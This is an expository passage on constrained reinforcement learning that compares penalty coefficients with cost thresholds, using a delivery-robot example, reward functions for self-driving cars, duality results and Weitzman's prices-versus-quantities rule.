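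Another approach is to measure the threshold. Zuo and He (2025), in *Ensuring Safety in an Uncertain Environment*, study agents that estimate unknown, randomly varying thresholds from their interactions with the environment. Over T episodes, both the lost reward and the total violation grow roughly in proportion to the square root of T, so their averages per episode shrink towards zero. This suits a limit that is a fact about the surroundings, such as how much load a power supply can carry, but a delivery robot can't learn from driving around how many collisions the public will tolerate.

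People can also judge examples and let a program work out the number. *Concurrent Learning of Policy and Unknown Safety Constraints in Reinforcement Learning* (2024) starts with a safety rule whose numbers are blank and a small set of labelled examples, and fills in the numbers while the policy trains. In *TraCeS*, the agent is told only whether each whole run was acceptable, not the cost function or the threshold. But in the benchmark tests, a hidden threshold generates those labels. The tests show that a program can learn to respect a consistent limit, but not whether people's judgments would be consistent enough for a program to learn a limit from them.

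### Event rates and limits from outside

Roy and colleagues, who worked on video game characters, offer a simpler remedy. They allow only indicator costs and divide the total by the combined weight of all the steps. The threshold is then the share of time for which an event may occur, a number between 0 and 1. In one of their tasks, an agent must look at a marker 90 per cent of the time and stay off forbidden terrain 99 per cent of the time. They argue that a designer can specify such numbers with little or no tuning, and without the preliminary run that Zhang and colleagues use.

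This removes the dependence on episode length and discounting. It also works when the time step changes, provided the event has a duration. The share of time a robot spends touching someone, for example, doesn't depend on how often the software checks. But if an event registers on only one step, checking twice as often halves its rate per step.

The range from 0 to 1 is most helpful for common events. If the delivery robot's software runs ten steps per second, 1,000 hours contain 36 million steps. Policy C's 20 contact steps are then a rate of about 0.0000006, and all five policies have rates between zero and roughly two in a million, so the range is little help to an operator choosing among them.

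Indicator costs also leave out severity. A contact that brushes a sleeve counts the same as one that breaks a leg if both last equally long. The designer can define the event as a contact above a certain force, but then has one more number to justify. Roy and colleagues add that the rate describes the agent's behavior only if the constraint restricts the agent and training finds a feasible policy.

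Safety Gym is a good test of the remedy because its costs were already indicators. A rate of 2.5 per cent is easier to understand than a total of 25, but a designer can't tell from it whether 2.5 per cent is acceptable, or why the limit should not be 1 per cent.

Sometimes the designer doesn't have to choose the threshold. If a city licenses delivery robots on condition that they average no more than five collisions per 1,000 hours, the operator can enter d = 5. The city, rather than the operator, then has to defend the limit against the charge that it is arbitrary, and it presumably has better means of doing so than an engineer does.

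Outside limits rarely settle every threshold, though. Ding and colleagues describe a system in which several users share a fixed total budget. The total comes from outside, but someone must still decide how much each user gets, and those shares are the thresholds that training needs. If a city limited collisions across a whole fleet, the delivery firm would likewise have to decide how many to allot to the robots on crowded streets and how many to the rest.

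## The case that a penalty is a price

Defenders of the penalty coefficient, λ, point out that it is measured in reward per unit of cost. When the reward is money, as it is for the delivery robot, λ is the most the designer will pay to avoid one more unit of harm. People make similar decisions when they consider whether a safer car is worth the extra money. On this view, a designer who picks a threshold also sets a price, but may not know what it is.

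### The price inside a threshold

Tightening the delivery robot's cap from ten collisions to five costs $1,600 for each collision avoided, and tightening it from five to two costs $4,000 each. An operator who has the table and picks d = 5, which selects policy C, accepts the first price and rejects the second. That operator values avoiding a collision at between $1,600 and $4,000, the same range as the penalty coefficients that select C.

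The general version of this argument uses the trade-off curve, which plots the best reward attainable at each level of cost. The shadow price is the slope of that curve at the chosen threshold. With only five policies the curve has corners, where the slope depends on whether the threshold is loosened or tightened. A firm that ran policy C for four-fifths of the robot's hours and D for the rest would average six collisions and earn $73,600. Loosening the cap from five to six therefore brings in $1,600, while tightening it to four, by mixing C with B, loses $4,000. On a smooth curve the two figures would be equal, and a threshold would imply a single price. Convex problems are, roughly, those in which each further cut in cost loses at least as much reward as the one before. For these problems, Ramirez and colleagues prove that the best solution under a threshold is also a best solution under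 fixed coefficients equal to the multipliers.

An implied price may not match what anyone thinks avoiding a collision is worth. An operator who sets d = 5 without the table doesn't know what D would have earned, and so hasn't turned it down. But Lagrangian training gives that operator an estimate of the implied price. On the delivery robot, the multiplier stopped at 2, and with a step size of 0.2 it would have stopped at 3, which is also in the range that selects C. If the operator had set d = 0, the multiplier would have had to rise above 10, and the operator could then have asked whether avoiding one collision was worth more than $10,000. Inventory managers similarly work out what cost of running short a service target implies.

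Implied prices also help a firm that has to divide a limit among several robots. Suppose two robots have the same table, but different engineers set their caps at 2 and 10. The robots follow B and D, have 12 collisions between them and earn $140,000. With a single price of $2,000 per collision, both would follow C, have ten collisions and earn $144,000. The separate caps lead to more collisions and lower earnings because the cap of 2 implies a price of $4,000 or more per collision, while the cap of 10 implies $1,600 or less. The difference may be deliberate if the first robot passes a school, but the firm should know about it.

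Sometimes engineers know the limits and calculate the penalty weights from them. Park, Min and colleagues (2020), in *Reinforcement learning with distance-based incentive/penalty (DIP) updates*, train an agent to run a microgrid, a small local power system whose generators and batteries have physical limits. When the agent picks an action outside those limits, a program finds the nearest permitted action and the shadow price of each limit. The shadow price measures how much closer the permitted action could get to the agent's choice if that limit were slightly looser. The penalty then weights each violation by the shadow price of the limit it breaks. This works because a generator's capacity is known, unlike the acceptable number of collisions.

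### Checking a penalty before training

The 2019 argument against coefficients was that nobody can tell before training whether a coefficient is right. In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) partly answer this with a check that needs only arithmetic. They reviewed 19 publications on reinforcement learning for self-driving cars and studied ten of the reward functions closely, usually with help from the people who wrote them.

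The check compares three drives. In one the car crashes halfway to its destination, in another it stays parked, and in the last it arrives safely. Knox and colleagues look for the probability of success, p, at which the reward function rates driving and staying parked equally:

G(parked) = p × G(success) + (1 − p) × G(crash),

where G is the total reward for a drive. The ratio p/(1 − p) is the number of successful drives that offset one crash. Adding the half drive before the crash and multiplying by the length of the route gives a break-even distance in kilometres per collision. If the car crashes more often than that, the reward function favors leaving it parked.

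One of the reward functions, for crossing an intersection, subtracts 0.01 for every 0.2-second time step and 10 for a collision, and adds 1 for getting across. A successful crossing takes about four seconds and scores 0.8. A crash halfway scores −10.1, and waiting out the 20-second time limit scores −1. Compared with waiting, crossing gains 1.8 and crashing loses 9.1, so about five successful crossings offset one crash. Each crossing covers about 20 metres, which puts the break-even distance at 0.11 km per collision.

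The table gives the scores for five of the reward functions.

| Task | Crash halfway | Stay parked | Arrive safely | Safe drives that offset one crash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crossing an intersection | −10.1 | −1 | 0.8 | 5 |
| Driving among pedestrians (LeTS-Drive) | −2,342 | −120 | −31.4 | 25 |
| Driving round a roundabout | 601.5 | −50 | 1,225 | None needed |
| Driving in a simulated town (CARLA) | 501 | 0 | 1,003 | None needed |
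| Driving in a simulated town (CIRL) | 16,900 | 0 | 36,000 | None needed |

(For LeTS-Drive, Knox and colleagues print a crash score of −515.71. Their formula and assumed speed give −2,342, which also matches their break-even distance of 1.02 km.)

The check applied to only nine of the ten reward functions, because collisions seem to be impossible in the tenth task. Seven of the nine give a crash a higher score than staying parked, although one of the seven is for a racing video game, which Knox and colleagues say nobody should judge by real-world standards. The CIRL function, for example, subtracts 100 points for hitting a pedestrian but adds 60 points for every tenth of a second at 60 km/h, so the car makes up for the penalty in less than a fifth of a second.

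Knox and colleagues also compared the break-even distances with human accident rates. Under the strictest of the nine functions, LeTS-Drive, a car could crash 2,000 times as often as their rough estimate for a drunk American driver aged 16 or 17 and still break even. The calculations rest on assumed speeds and route lengths, but different assumptions are unlikely to close a gap that wide.

Knox and colleagues acknowledge that an untrained car given a realistic penalty may learn never to move. They suggest starting with a small penalty and raising it to its true value as the driving improves. The penalty then changes during training, as in a Lagrangian method, but its final value is a price the designer chose in advance.

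The same check works on the delivery robot. If an operator expects it to earn about $72 an hour, λ = 2 makes one collision worth about 28 hours of work. The robot would therefore keep working even if it hit someone every 30 hours, which may persuade the operator to raise λ before training. The operator still can't tell how many collisions the trained robot will have, because that depends on the rest of the table. Ray and colleagues' objection about the missing map therefore still holds, but a designer can work out before training what trade-off a coefficient would make the robot accept.

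The result also depends on the time limit. The intersection task allows 60 seconds instead of 20 when something blocks the car's view, but the collision penalty stays at 10. Waiting out the full 60 seconds scores −3, so if a crossing still takes four seconds, fewer than two crossings offset a crash.

These findings give only limited support to the case for penalties. All eight research teams that described their design process to Knox and colleagues had adjusted their reward functions by trial and error until the car drove well enough. If people reasoned easily about penalties as prices, someone should have noticed that a crash scored better than staying parked. To show how lenient the penalties were, Knox and colleagues converted them into kilometres per collision, a rate of harm like those used in thresholds.

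### Taking the price from outside

A designer who can't name a price may be able to use an existing one. Governments put a money value on preventing deaths to decide, for example, whether a safety rule is worth its cost. The value of a statistical life is what people will pay for a small reduction in the risk of death, scaled up to one expected death. If 100,000 people would each pay $142 to remove a 1 in 100,000 risk of dying, the value is $14.2 million. The US Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021) currently gives this figure, which took effect in March 2026 and applies to analyses with a base year of 2025.

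To turn this figure into a coefficient, the delivery firm needs to know how often a collision kills someone. Suppose one collision in 10,000 does. The expected loss of life is then valued at $1,420 per collision. If injuries, repairs and claims add $580 on average, the total is $2,000, so λ = 2 and the robot follows policy C.

The operator has replaced a question about values with a question about accident statistics, which may be no easier to answer for a new kind of robot. With the other costs fixed at $580, policy C is the right choice if the chance of death per collision is between about 1 in 14,000 and 1 in 4,200. If it is 1 in 2,000, the price rises to $7,680 and B is the right choice. If it is 1 in 100,000, the price falls to $722 and D is the right choice. But the operator can look for evidence about the chance of death, and two operators who disagree about λ can find out whether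 they disagree about that risk or about the value of a life.

Knox and colleagues propose measuring a self-driving car's reward in money. The reward for a drive would be the expected change in net profit for everyone the drive affects, including people outside the car. They were surprised by how many of these effects already have a price. The US Department of Transportation's *Economic Values Used in Analyses* lists dollar values for deaths, injuries and travel time, so a designer could express both the harm from fast driving and the delay from slow driving in dollars. Rewards in money are common in tasks such as stock trading, but Knox and colleagues knew of nobody who had used them to train a self-driving car.

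Some effects are hard to price. Knox and colleagues point out that a driver who breaks the law may pay a fine, lose hours in court or go to prison, with no obvious way to convert one into another. Progress towards the destination is also hard to price. If the reward is a fixed amount per kilometre covered, a taxi that always stops halfway scores the same as one that completes half its trips and cancels the rest, but most passengers would prefer the taxi that cancels.

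Official prices also change, and experts dispute them. The Department of Transportation's $9.1 million figure was for 2012, so a coefficient based on it would have needed regular updates. The US Consumer Product Safety Commission proposed doubling the value for children, and a notice in the Federal Register (2026) quotes the economist W. Kip Viscusi's objection that there was "no sound rationale" for the commission's approach. A designer who borrows an official price can at least point to a published method, which critics can then dispute.

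### When a coefficient stops being a price

Treating a penalty as a price requires a reward measured in money, or in something that people can convert into money. Many research rewards, such as the simulated humanoid's mix of speed, bonuses and penalties, use invented points that nobody can convert.

Even a reward that starts out as money can stop measuring money if engineers add shaping terms, which are extra rewards that encourage behaviour likely to help the agent learn. Knox and colleagues were confident that 13 of the 19 publications did this, for example by rewarding a car for overtaking or penalizing it for changing lanes. Suppose the delivery firm adds a bonus for speed, worth 0, 2, 4, 8 and 16 points to policies A to E. With λ = 2, the scores become 40, 58, 66, 68 and 60. Policy D now scores higher than policy C, and the robot has twice as many collisions, although the operator still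 thinks of the coefficient as $2,000 per collision.

Automatic reward normalisation causes a similar problem. Some training software divides rewards by a running estimate of how much they vary, because neural networks tend to learn better from numbers of a moderate size. If the software divides the earnings but not the penalty, the price of a collision changes whenever the estimate does. With earnings divided by 4, λ = 2 amounts to a price of $8,000 per collision, which favors policy B. If the divisor later falls to 0.5, the same coefficient amounts to $1,000, which favors D. An engineer can avoid this by subtracting the penalty from the earnings before normalising, so that both are scaled together.

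Defenders of penalties reply that these faults lie in the reward's units, not in penalties themselves. Support for this comes from Knox and colleagues, who advise designers to reward the outcomes they want, keep shaping terms separate from the true reward, and use shaping methods that provably leave the best policies unchanged. None of the eight closely studied papers with shaping terms described such a separation. A threshold doesn't fix a bad reward either, because the agent still pursues whatever reward it can get without exceeding the threshold.

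The reply is right in principle, but a cap still limits collisions when the reward changes. With the speed bonus, d = 5 still selects policy C, because no number of bonus points can make up for a sixth collision. The reply also does little for a designer whose reward consists of invented points, because the coefficient isn't a price until someone rebuilds the reward in dollars.

### The dispute over probability limits

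Management scientists had a similar argument in the 1970s and 1980s about how to plan under uncertainty. In chance-constrained programming, which Abraham Charnes and William Cooper helped to develop in the 1950s, the planner limits the probability that something goes wrong, which resembles setting a threshold. In stochastic programming with recourse, the planner states what it will cost to correct the problem afterwards, and this cost resembles a penalty coefficient.

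*Stochastic Programming and Decision Analysis* (Blau, 1974) gives an example in which a probability limit makes information harmful. Someone who maximises expected value can always ignore a forecast, so a free forecast should never make them worse off, and a perfect forecast should be worth at least as much as an imperfect one. In Blau's example, both forecasts had negative value, and the perfect one was worse.

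The delivery robot can have the same problem. Suppose it earns $100 a day on a fast route and $60 on a slow one. On one day in ten there is ice, which always causes a collision on the fast route. The operator's rule is that the probability of a collision, given everything known that morning, must not exceed 10 per cent. Without a forecast, the robot can take the fast route every day and earn $100. With a perfect forecast, it must take the slow route on icy days, and its average falls by $4 to $96. A forecast that predicts only half of the icy days and gives no false alarms leaves a risk of about 5 per cent on the other days, so the robot can still take the fast route on those days, and its average falls by only $2 to $98.

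Suppose a price of $200 per collision replaces the limit. Without a forecast, the fast route is worth $80 a day after the penalty. The poor forecast raises this to $88 and the perfect one to $96. Forecasts become valuable because they prevent collisions. Under the limit, preventing more collisions added no value because the operator was already within it.

Charnes and Cooper (1975), in *A Comment on Blau's Dilemma in "Stochastic Programming" and Bayesian Decision Analysis*, responded by describing results that Blau "believes lead to a dilemma". Hogan, Morris and Thompson (1981), in *Decision Problems Under Risk and Chance Constrained Programming*, then broadened the criticism. They distinguished mathematical from economic equivalence and argued that a planner who switches to a probability limit loses much of the practical usefulness of stating costs. They found little evidence in published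 applications that planners used such limits with the necessary care, and called the technique "seriously deficient" as a way of modelling decisions.

Charnes and Cooper (1983), in *Response to "Decision Problems Under Risk and Chance Constrained Programming"*, replied that their critics had condemned a whole field because of a very simple artificial example, and had analysed that example wrongly. Hogan, Morris and Thompson (1984), in *Reply to Professors Charnes and Cooper Concerning Their Response*, answered that this issue was tangential and did not affect their own conclusions.

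The argument over Blau's example continued into 1987. In 1985, Ravi Jagannathan had shown that information behaves normally if the planner's problem includes a suitable utility function, a formula that scores outcomes by how much the planner values them. LaValle's *Response to "Use of Sample Information in Stochastic Recourse and Chance-Constrained Programming Models"* (1987) objected that adding this function produces a different problem, so Blau's example stands. Jagannathan's *Response* (1987) disputed LaValle's reasoning with a counterexample. In the same issue of the journal, Nau's *Blau's Dilemma Revisited* used a numerical example to show how difficult it is to explain the value of information under a probability limit.

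Blau's dilemma does not carry over directly to a cap on average cost. In the example above, the operator has to meet the limit again each morning, after reading the forecast. If the limit applied to the average over all days, the robot could ignore the forecast, take the fast route every day and still earn $100, so information would never make the operator worse off. The dilemma is therefore a stronger objection to limits that must hold in every situation, such as the per-state limits that Ray and colleagues list, than to the threshold d. But under the average limit, a forecast that could prevent every collision would still be worth nothing to the operator, whereas under a penalty of $200 per collision it would be worth $16 a day.

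### Preferences and requirements

Ramirez and colleagues argue for constraints only when a requirement is non-negotiable. They say a penalty is often more natural for soft preferences, regularizers (terms that discourage needless complexity in a model) and proxy quantities with no clear threshold. A hard limit on these may separate acceptable from unacceptable more sharply than the problem warrants. They advise designers to decide whether a quantity is a preference or a requirement before thinking about algorithms.

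The delivery robot's motor noise is a preference in this sense. Quieter is better at every volume, and no decibel level separates acceptable noise from unacceptable noise. Any limit an operator set would be arbitrary, but the operator could ask the neighbours what they would pay for a quieter street.

Collisions are harder to classify. One test is to ask the operator whether they would accept a sixth collision for an extra million dollars. An operator who says yes has a price and only needs to work out what it is. One who refuses because the city would withdraw the robot's licence has a requirement. Others may refuse because they think it is wrong to put a price on hitting a pedestrian. But if they run policy C, knowing that it will hit about five people every 1,000 hours and that policy A would hit nobody, they have accepted those collisions for $32,000.

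## When the two numbers produce the same behaviour and when they part

If every threshold had a coefficient that produced the same behaviour, a designer could set whichever number was easier to think about, and a program could work out the other during training.

A designer can always replace a coefficient with a threshold that keeps the same policy optimal. Suppose policy C scores highest under some coefficient, and the designer sets the threshold at C's cost. No policy within that threshold can earn more reward than C, because it would then have scored higher than C under the coefficient too. The reverse is not always possible because, as Ramirez and colleagues point out, thresholds can reach every efficient trade-off, including some that no fixed weighting reaches.

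### Why a matching coefficient usually exists

In a convex problem, the matching coefficient is the multiplier at the solution, which is the shadow price from the previous section. Reinforcement learning problems are not convex in the policy, so that result doesn't cover them. Paternain, Chamon and colleagues (2019) proved in *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap* that a matching coefficient still exists under mild conditions.

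The proof compares the highest reward J_R that a policy can achieve while keeping its cost J_C within the threshold d with a bound based on the Lagrangian score, J_R − λ(J_C − d). For any λ ≥ 0, the highest score over all policies is at least as large as the best feasible reward, because the best feasible policy is one of those policies and its penalty, λ(J_C − d), is zero or negative. The dual problem is to find the λ that makes this highest score as low as possible. The duality gap is the difference between that lowest value and the best feasible reward.

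For the delivery robot with d = 5, D has the highest score at λ = 1 and B has the highest at λ = 5, both with a score of 75. At λ = 2, C has the highest score, which is 72. No λ gives a lower maximum, and C also earns 72, so the gap is zero.

Paternain and colleagues show that the gap is zero if rewards and costs are bounded and some policy has an expected cost strictly below the threshold. They describe each policy by how often the agent takes each action in each state, with later steps given less weight. Expected reward and expected cost are both weighted sums of these frequencies. For any two policies, a third has frequencies halfway between theirs, so its expected reward and cost are also halfway between theirs. The trade-off curve therefore cannot have a dent, because randomising between the policies on either side would fill it.

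Neural networks cannot represent every policy exactly, but Paternain and colleagues show that the resulting error can be small. If a network can match any policy's action probabilities to within ε, the resulting frequencies differ by at most ε/(1 − γ) in total, where γ is the discount factor. At γ = 0.99 this bound is 100ε, so the network has to be more accurate when the distant future counts for more. Even if the network can represent a close enough policy, training may still fail to find it.

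They conclude that weights and thresholds "trace the same Pareto front", meaning the same trade-off curve. They add that specifying the problem with constraints is often considerably simpler, because the relationship between a weight and the resulting cost is not trivial. The theorem doesn't support that remark, since it guarantees that a matching weight exists but doesn't address which number a person would find easier to specify.

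### When the matching coefficient only produces a tie

Even when a matching price exists, it may not determine what the agent does. Suppose the operator sets d = 3.5. If the robot has to follow one policy all the time, its best choice is B, which earns $60,000. If it can split its hours equally between B and C, it averages 3.5 collisions and earns $66,000.

The matching coefficient is λ = 4. At that value, B, C and every mix of the two score 52, so training could produce any of them. A slightly higher coefficient gives B and a slightly lower one gives C, so no coefficient selects only the even mix.

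The blog post *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* has an even smaller example, with two states, left and right, where only the first step counts. An agent on the right can only stay there, which earns 1 point. An agent on the left can stay and earn nothing, or move right and earn 1 point. A second reward is identical except that moving right loses 1 point, and the constraint is that this second reward must average at least zero.

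Suppose the agent starts on the left in 80 runs out of 100. The 20 runs that start on the right earn 20 points of the second reward, so the agent can move in at most 20 of the other 80. It should therefore move one time in four when it starts on the left, for an average main reward of 0.4. An agent that couldn't randomise would have to stay on the left every time it started there, and would average 0.2.

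Adding the second reward to the first with a weight λ gives moving right a score of 1 − λ and staying a score of 0. With λ below 1 the agent always moves, with λ above 1 it never moves, and at λ = 1 both actions score the same. The best multiplier is 1, but training with it does not favour moving one time in four over any other policy. Training could produce a policy that always moves, which lowers the second reward to an average of −0.6. The post calls the belief that the best multiplier is enough the "scalarization fallacy".

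Behaviour under a threshold also depends on how often each situation comes up. If the agent in the example started on the left in only 60 runs out of 100, it could move in 40 of those 60 without exceeding the threshold. Under a fixed weight other than 1, it would make the same choice on the left however often it started there. A delivery robot with a cap on average collisions could take more risks on busy streets if it spent more of its time on quiet ones.

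*State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues, 2021), by the four researchers who proved the 2019 theorem, gives a case in which the tie includes every policy. An agent monitors two sites from a base. From the base it must go to one of the sites, and at a site it can stay or return to base. It has to spend at least a third of its time at each site, and as much of the rest as possible at the base. If it chooses between its two options at random every time, it spends a third of its time in each place, which is the best solution.

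It can't learn this from fixed weights. Suppose a step at the base earns 1 point and steps at the two sites earn λ₁ and λ₂.

- If both weights are below 1, the agent spends half its time at the base, and the remaining half can't cover the two thirds that the sites need.
- If λ₁ is above 1 and larger than λ₂, the agent stays at the first site for good.
- If both weights equal 1, every step earns one point, so all policies tie, including one that never visits the second site.

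Calvo-Fullana and colleagues say that constrained reinforcement learning can solve problems that fixed weights cannot. This is compatible with their earlier theorem. They prove that the best constrained policies are always among those that score highest at the best multipliers, but other policies may score just as high. The two problems can therefore have a zero gap, meaning the same best value, and still have different sets of best policies. *Reward is enough for convex MDPs* (2021) makes a related point, showing that no unchanging reward function can express a wider class of goals that includes constrained MDPs.

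Letting training adjust the multiplier doesn't fully solve the problem. With d = 3.5 and a step size of 0.1, the delivery robot's λ climbs to 3.9 and then alternates between 4.05 and 3.9, while the robot alternates between B and C. Averaged over these rounds, the robot has 3.5 collisions and earns $66,000. But when training stops, the operator will have either B or C.

Calvo-Fullana and colleagues address this by continuing to adjust λ after training. They train one policy that takes the current multipliers as input, so it can act appropriately whatever their values. When the agent falls behind at one site, the multiplier for that site rises and the agent goes there. They prove that, under standard assumptions, the agent meets its requirements in the long run and earns close to the best possible reward. In a larger test, an agent had to spend at least 20, 15, 10 and 5 per cent of its time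 in four regions, and it met all four requirements in each of 100 runs. The blog post suggests updating the multiplier faster than the policy, the reverse of the usual practice. This worked in a simulation with one state and two actions, although the post says a complete analysis was still missing.

How much the ties matter depends on the task. A monitoring agent's whole job is to divide its time, so fixed weights are useless for it. An operator who wanted 3.5 collisions and got 2 or 5 might not mind, since few people could say why they had chosen 3.5. The jump would also be smaller if training could produce many policies between B and C, each giving up a little more reward per collision avoided than the last.

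Some operators wouldn't want a random mix of policies. According to the blog post, randomised behaviour is hard to sell in applications such as autonomous driving because it raises questions about accountability and explainability. A delivery firm might have to tell an injured pedestrian that a random draw had put the robot on its riskier policy that morning. An agent with one threshold never needs to randomise in more than one state, so the firm could limit this problem. Ruling out randomness altogether makes the computation harder. Checking whether any non-random policy meets a set of thresholds is NP-hard, which means that no known method is fast on all large problems.

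### When no coefficient selects the right solution

If the operator rules out randomising between policies, the trade-off curve can have dents, and a policy inside a dent is never optimal under any penalty coefficient, even in a tie. Suppose the delivery robot has another policy, F, with 3.5 collisions and earnings of $64,000. A threshold of 3.5 selects F. But F needs a coefficient above 5.33 to beat C and one below 2.67 to beat B, so no coefficient selects it.

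Ramirez and colleagues give a mathematical example of the same problem. The designer has to choose a number x between 0 and π/2 that makes cos x as small as possible while keeping sin x at or below some limit. With a limit of 0.5, the best choice is x = π/6, where cos x is about 0.87. If a penalty replaces the limit, the designer minimises cos x + c sin x instead. For any c below 1, the best choice is π/2, where sin x is 1, twice the limit. For any c above 1, it is 0, where sin x is 0 and cos x is 1, its worst possible value. At c = 1, both are equally good. Even when c is set to the multiplier from the constrained solution, about 0.58, the best choice is still π/2.

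The example depends on the designer having to choose a single x. If the designer could toss a coin to choose between 0 and π/2, sin x would average 0.5, within the limit, and cos x would also average 0.5, well below 0.87. The example therefore doesn't contradict Paternain and colleagues, whose agents can randomise. But it applies to many requirements on a single trained model. For example, a phone with room for a 50-megabyte model can't use one that is sometimes 10 megabytes and sometimes 90.

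A designer can't easily tell in advance whether the curve has a dent. Ramirez and colleagues observe that checking would require knowing the curve near the limit, which means solving the constrained problem first. Their Lagrangian method found the right x at every limit they tested, but only with damped updates to the multiplier. Without damping, the method doesn't converge on this example. A threshold describes the right problem here, but the designer still needs an algorithm that can solve it.

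Uncertainty about the environment can also bring back the duality gap for agents that randomise. *Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality* (2025) gives an example in which one of the environment's probabilities could lie anywhere in a range. The gap is positive, and it disappears when the range shrinks to a single value. This could affect a delivery firm that wants its cap to hold in the worst conditions the robot might meet, as well as in average ones.

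### When conditions change

A threshold and a coefficient can also select the same policy at first and different policies later. Suppose one operator sets d = 5, another sets λ = 1.8 and a third sets λ = 3.5, and all three start with policy C. Then either better sensors halve the collisions under every policy or a rainy season doubles them, while earnings stay the same. Each operator retrains the robot with the original number and accepts only a single policy.

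| Conditions | d = 5 | λ = 1.8 | λ = 3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | C, 5 collisions, $72,000 | C, 5 collisions, $72,000 | C, 5 collisions, $72,000 |
| Better sensors | D, 5 collisions, $80,000 | D, 5 collisions, $80,000 | C, 2.5 collisions, $72,000 |
| Rain | B, 4 collisions, $60,000 | C, 10 collisions, $72,000 | B, 4 collisions, $60,000 |

With better sensors, the cap lets the firm turn all of the extra safety into earnings. The robot drives more aggressively, and pedestrians get hit as often as before. With λ = 3.5, pedestrians get the whole benefit, because switching from C to D would now add 2.5 collisions and $8,000, or $3,200 per collision, which is less than the $3,500 penalty. An operator with λ = 1.8 would switch, so a coefficient doesn't guarantee that pedestrians gain from better sensors. Most of the coefficients that first led to C would now lead to D.

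In the rain, C's collisions rise to ten, so the cap of d = 5 rules it out and the robot follows the safer B. The operator with λ = 1.8 keeps C, because moving to B would give up $2,000 for each collision avoided. That operator's robot now hits twice as many people as before, even though nobody changed λ.

In *Prices vs. Quantities Revisited*, Pizer describes the same difference in climate policy. A carbon tax fixes what firms will pay to cut one more tonne of emissions but leaves total emissions uncertain, while a quota or tradable permits fix the total but leave the cost of the last cut uncertain.

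As with the doubled delivery fees in the first section, the right response to the rain depends on what the operator meant by the number. The robot with λ = 1.8 would breach a licence that allows five collisions, but if a collision does $1,800 worth of harm, the capped robot wastes money by spending $2,000 to avoid each one.

All of this assumes that the firm retrains the robot. If it doesn't, the robot will keep following C in the rain and have ten collisions, whichever number the operator chose. A cap keeps harm down in new conditions only if someone measures the harm and adjusts the robot.

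### Weitzman's rule for choosing between a limit and a price

*Prices vs. Quantities*, a 1974 paper by the economist Martin Weitzman, gives a formula for when a limit or a price works better under uncertainty. It considers a planner who wants a firm to produce some good, such as clean air, but doesn't know exactly what it will cost the firm. The planner can order an amount, or set a price per unit and let the firm decide how much to produce. With perfect information, the two methods give the same result if the problem is convex.

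For the delivery robot, the good is collisions avoided and the cost is lost earnings. The operator is the planner, and the training algorithm takes the place of the firm, because it discovers how much each avoided collision costs and responds to the price. In slightly simplified notation, Weitzman's result is

Δ ≈ σ²(k − b) / 2k².

- Δ is the expected advantage of the best price over the best limit. If it is negative, the limit is better.
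- σ² is the variance of the planner's error about the marginal cost, which is the cost of avoiding one more collision.
- k is how fast the marginal cost rises as the robot avoids more collisions.
- b is how fast the benefit of avoiding one more collision falls as the robot avoids more of them. Equivalently, it is how much worse each further collision is than the one before.

(Weitzman writes C″ for k and −B″ for b.)

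Suppose the operator expects the last collision avoided under the plan to cost $2,000 to avoid, but the true cost is equally likely to be $1,000 or $3,000. With costs in thousands of dollars, the variance σ² is 1. Suppose also that each further collision costs $500 more to avoid than the one before, so k = 0.5. Under a limit, the robot avoids the planned number of collisions whatever the cost. Under a price of $2,000 per collision, it avoids two more than planned if the true cost is $1,000 and two fewer if it is $3,000.

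If b = 0.1, Δ is 0.8, so the penalty is worth $800 more on average than the limit. Under the penalty, the robot saves money when caution is expensive, and the extra collisions are only slightly worse than the ones before them. If b = 0.9, Δ is −0.8 and the limit is worth $800 more, because the harm from the extra collisions far exceeds the firm's savings.

A limit is therefore better when harm rises steeply past some level, and a price is better when lost performance rises steeply. Weitzman's examples of steep harm include a river that becomes unfit for swimming once pollution reaches a certain level, and an emergency rescue that needs a certain number of flights. Offering airlines a price for those flights and hoping enough planes turn up could be disastrous.

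The operator can use this to choose between a penalty coefficient and a cost threshold. If the tenth collision hurts someone as badly as the first, b is zero and the penalty is always better under the formula. If the city withdraws the robot's licence after a sixth collision, the harm to the firm jumps at that point and a threshold is better. A threshold is also better if harm rises quickly above Ray and colleagues' saturation point, the level below which reducing cost further makes the system no safer.

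Weitzman also wrote that naming the right price is generally "neither easier nor harder" than naming the right quantity, since a planner needs the same information about costs and benefits for both. That is true in general, but there seem to be exceptions at two extremes. If every collision does the same harm, the right price is the value of that harm, and the operator can set it without knowing anything about earnings. If harm jumps when collisions reach a known level, the right limit is usually that level, and the operator needs only a rough idea of the earnings at stake. Between these extremes, an operator who knows only the harm can't work out either number.

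The formula is an approximation for small uncertainties, and it assumes that the firm always finds its most profitable response, which a training algorithm may not. The formula also explains why d = 3.5 caused trouble earlier. When the robot can mix policies, its trade-off curve is made of straight segments between the five original policies. On each segment k is zero, so a tiny error in the penalty coefficient moves the robot from one end to the other. Weitzman finds that a limit has an overwhelming advantage over a price on such segments, and that the two do equally well at the corners between them. He suspected that planners who were unsure about k and b would often prefer limits, because a price is more likely to lead to a very bad result.

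Uncertainty about the harm from a collision affects both methods equally, so it drops out of the formula unless harm and lost earnings rise together. Suppose orders pay best when children are leaving school, and collisions do the most damage then too. A robot with a fixed penalty would become less careful at that time, so this pattern favors a limit.

Weitzman (2019), in *Prices versus Quantities across Jurisdictions*, later found that the rule still holds for each of several governments whose pollution affects the others, if their uncertainties are independent. But *Prices vs. Quantities with Endogenous Cost Structure* shows that k and b alone don't determine the choice when the regulation influences the firm's cost structure. This could apply to a delivery firm that can respond to a cap or a price by buying better sensors.

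A planner can also combine a limit with a price. *Prices vs. Quantities Revisited* (1997) finds that a strict limit on carbon emissions works much better with a high trigger price than alone, because the trigger price keeps the limit from becoming too expensive to meet. The paper's example uses a trigger price of $100 per tonne of carbon.

In Lagrangian training, the equivalent is a ceiling on the multiplier, λ. Suppose snow raises the robot's collisions to 2.75 times their original level, so B has 5.5 collisions. A strict cap of five would force the robot to switch to A, which would cost the firm $20,000, or about $3,600 per collision avoided. With a ceiling of $3,500 on λ, the robot would stay with B and exceed the cap by half a collision.

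## How many training runs each number takes to get right

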